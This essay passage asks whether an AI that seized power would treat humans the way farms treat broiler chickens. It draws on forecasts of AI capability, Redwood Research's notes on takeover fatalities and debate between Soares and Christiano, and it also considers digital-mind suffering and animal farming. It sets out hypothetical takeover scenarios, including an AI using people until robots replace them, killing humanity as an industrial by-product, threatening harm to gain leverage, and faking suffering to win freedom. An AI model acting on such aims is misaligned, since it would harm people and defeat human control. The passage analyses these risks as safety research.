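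The cheapest substitute for a worker is often something simpler than a humanoid robot. Ben Armstrong, a researcher at MIT, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". An AI could also redesign a factory so that the work no longer required hands. It is hard to say how long human labour would stay valuable, but years or perhaps a few decades seems more plausible than centuries.

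An indifferent AI could treat people very badly in that time. It would start with billions of adults it had not paid to raise, so it could use each of them for as long as their work was worth more than their upkeep. If it expected robots to replace them in three years, it would gain nothing by preventing a disease that takes ten years to develop. But workers can strike or sabotage equipment, so an AI that still needed them might find decent pay and conditions cheaper than guards.

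Even the worst version would differ from a farm because people take much longer to raise. A broiler is ready for slaughter in about seven weeks, but a child takes fifteen years or more to become a capable worker. An AI that expected to have good robots by then might force one generation to work, but it would have no reason to breed more people for their labour.

### Judgement and data

Mental work might become worthless to an AI even sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the "time horizons" of AI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the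 tasks involve software and have answers that are easy to check.

Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to judge. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

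Forecasters disagree about how long people will keep this advantage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by some point in 2027 an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their forecast assumes that developers do not deliberately slow down. People could still add something to the automated team at that point.

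Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam calculates that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's figures for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. If OpenAI's figure also doubled every 3.6 months, it would be only about 18 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so people's judgement could stay useful for considerably longer.

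People are also a source of data. Salvador reports that Figure's robots completed only 9% of the household trials when the company trained them without its dataset of human behaviour. An AI might therefore want to observe people for a while. But it could keep the recordings, each new one would probably teach it less, and robots could eventually learn from their own attempts. Collecting this kind of data need not harm anyone, because it requires people to be living as they normally do at home. Experiments on fear or pain would be much worse for people.

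An AI that no longer needed human cooperation would also have little use for some knowledge about people. For example, knowing which of two essays a reader would prefer is useful for pleasing or persuading readers.

### Bargaining with other agents

An AI might also keep people because someone else wants them alive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI could spare people during a takeover to avoid losing its human allies. Later, it might meet aliens who would offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. It might even cooperate with distant agents that it could never contact but whose choices it could predict, which is called acausal trade.

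Human allies would lose their value once the AI was secure, perhaps within a few years. Humans could stay valuable for much longer if aliens might want to buy them. The AI might use the fewest resources to prepare for such a buyer by storing scans of human brains without running them. This would cause no suffering because nobody would be experiencing anything. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell such records to aliens. A buyer who cared about humans would presumably also want them to have good lives.

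The greater danger is that an AI might threaten to harm people to extract something from an agent who cared about them. Redwood Research considers such motives unlikely, but expects threats to lead to outcomes worse than death. Factory farming has little bearing on such threats.

### Indifference, slight concern and distorted concern

Once people were no longer useful, their survival would depend on the AI's attitude to them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the essay had skipped this question. Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year, because it would have to expand its industry without making the Earth uninhabitable.

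One of Soares's own figures supports the view that the stakes for the AI would be small. Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there, but admits that the memory is old and unchecked. If the figure is right, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

If sparing humans takes so few resources, a very weak preference for their survival could be enough. Christiano observes that humanity would willingly spend far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on many minor goals, including treating fictional characters well. An AI might similarly care a little about the civilization that created it. Christiano still thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. For example, the AIs might be fighting one another, or might be too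 weak to control people without killing many of them.

Soares answered that the essay was only about an utterly indifferent AI. Soares and Redwood Research hardly disagree about that case, since Redwood also expects that an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare people would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But Redwood puts the chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance of extinction after a takeover at only about 25%. A reader who accepted much of Redwood's reasoning put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15%.

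The argument that an AI would spare humanity because it would give up so little has a gap. Suppose sparing humanity meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion. If the AI values every galaxy equally, and values humanity less than one galaxy, it won't spare humanity however many galaxies it has. It will do so only if each extra galaxy matters less to it than the last, or if it sets aside some of its resources for minor goals.

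An AI that spared people might not preserve their way of life. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and replacing them with computer copies of their brains might take only about a trillionth. An AI that wanted to save people using as few resources as possible would therefore have a reason to choose shelters or copies. Their lives need not be bad, because an AI that cared even slightly about what people wanted could provide food, company and entertainment for eight billion of them with very few extra resources.

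Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's concern for humans, if it had any, to be distorted. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare such an AI to a conservationist who would gladly edit malaria-carrying mosquitoes or painful parasites out of nature. An AI might preserve a version of humanity edited to suit its own tastes. It might satisfy people's wishes for revenge as readily as those for love. Or it might put copies of their brains in a simulated world and leave them alone, where the first to master it could rule the others until the stars died out. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and doubt that an AI would do any of this.

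Of the three attitudes, distorted concern seems the most likely to keep people alive in bad conditions for a long time. An indifferent AI would do so only while it needed them. An AI with slight but accurate concern could easily make their lives pleasant. But an AI with distorted concern, which wanted humans to exist but didn't care how they felt, would have a lasting reason to preserve them and no reason to provide more than they needed to survive. It couldn't replace them with machines, because it would want the humans themselves. We can't infer from farming how likely an AI is to have such a preference, since that depends on how training shapes its goals.

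### Digital minds as a closer parallel

Digital minds would fit the farming precedent better than humans do, if they are possible at all.

| | Broiler chickens | Humans under an indifferent AI | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to keep them | Meat | Few lasting uses | The work someone made them to do |
| Time to produce another | About seven weeks | Fifteen years or more | As long as it takes to copy a program |
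| How the keeper could shape them | Breeding | Breeding or editing | Training and direct changes to the software |
| Is their sentience in dispute? | Rarely | No | Yes |

Caviola (2025) warns in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* that if people wrongly deny that some AIs are sentient, billions or trillions of them could suffer. The total could exceed all the suffering people have ever inflicted. Training an AI to perform better might make it suffer without anyone intending it, much as breeding chickens for meat made many of them lame. Companies might run huge numbers of distressing simulations for purposes as trivial as marketing or customer service.

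This could happen without an AI takeover, because ordinary companies would probably be the first to keep digital minds. Caviola notes that developers, consumers and policymakers would have an incentive not to recognise AI sentience if recognising it were expensive. Eating chicken may similarly make people more willing to believe that broilers have lives worth living. People might also care about AI companions but not about equally advanced systems that work out of sight, just as many people love dogs but eat pigs.

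Unlike a hen, a digital mind might be able to say that it was suffering, but its words would be weak evidence. An AI trained on human writing could describe pain it did not feel. If an AI did feel pain, its developer could have trained it never to say so.

Wrongly believing that AIs are sentient would be harmful too. Caviola points out that people might spend money on AIs instead of on helping humans or animals. They might also oppose safety measures, for example because they see efforts to align an AI's values with human ones as brainwashing. A dangerous AI could even fake suffering to gain more freedom.

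Another objection is that developers might build digital workers that enjoyed their work or felt nothing, though it is unclear whether such minds would be the most efficient. Digital minds could also become obsolete, as horses did. Replacing a horse with a tractor ended the suffering that the work had caused, but a company that deleted an outdated digital mind might replace it with a newer one that could also suffer.

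### Animal farming after advanced AI

Humans might also keep control of advanced AI and use it for their own purposes, which could either end animal farming or preserve it. Some animal advocates think farming could not survive for long. They argue that an AI that could do any research a person can, but much faster, should eventually find a way to make meat more cheaply than farms do. Self-replicating machines could then provide the factories. On this view, we shouldn't assume that today's bans on cultivated meat would still matter, because such powerful technology would also transform politics.

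Others are less confident, because some people might still insist on meat from real animals and governments might protect farmers. In the meantime, AI could make existing farms cheaper to run or help companies farm new species, such as octopuses. The values of one period could also become permanent, which is called "lock-in". If a government that regarded animals as mere resources used AI to make itself impossible to remove, people might later be unable to change how it treated animals.

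In the most extreme version, settlers take animal farms to other planets. Critics reply that people with the technology to settle space could use a planet's matter and energy far more productively. They would have to be extraordinarily attached to tradition to fill it with chicken farms, and people who lived as software would not need meat at all. Farming therefore seems unlikely to spread through space, but even rare exceptions could involve enormous numbers of animals. If people settled a billion planets and one in a thousand had as many farmed land animals as Earth has now, 31 quadrillion of these animals would be alive at a time.

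People who still wanted real meat and eggs might be rich enough to pay for better conditions but choose not to. Most shoppers in rich countries can already afford the extra 2 cents or so it costs to produce an egg in an aviary, but many still buy the cheaper eggs.
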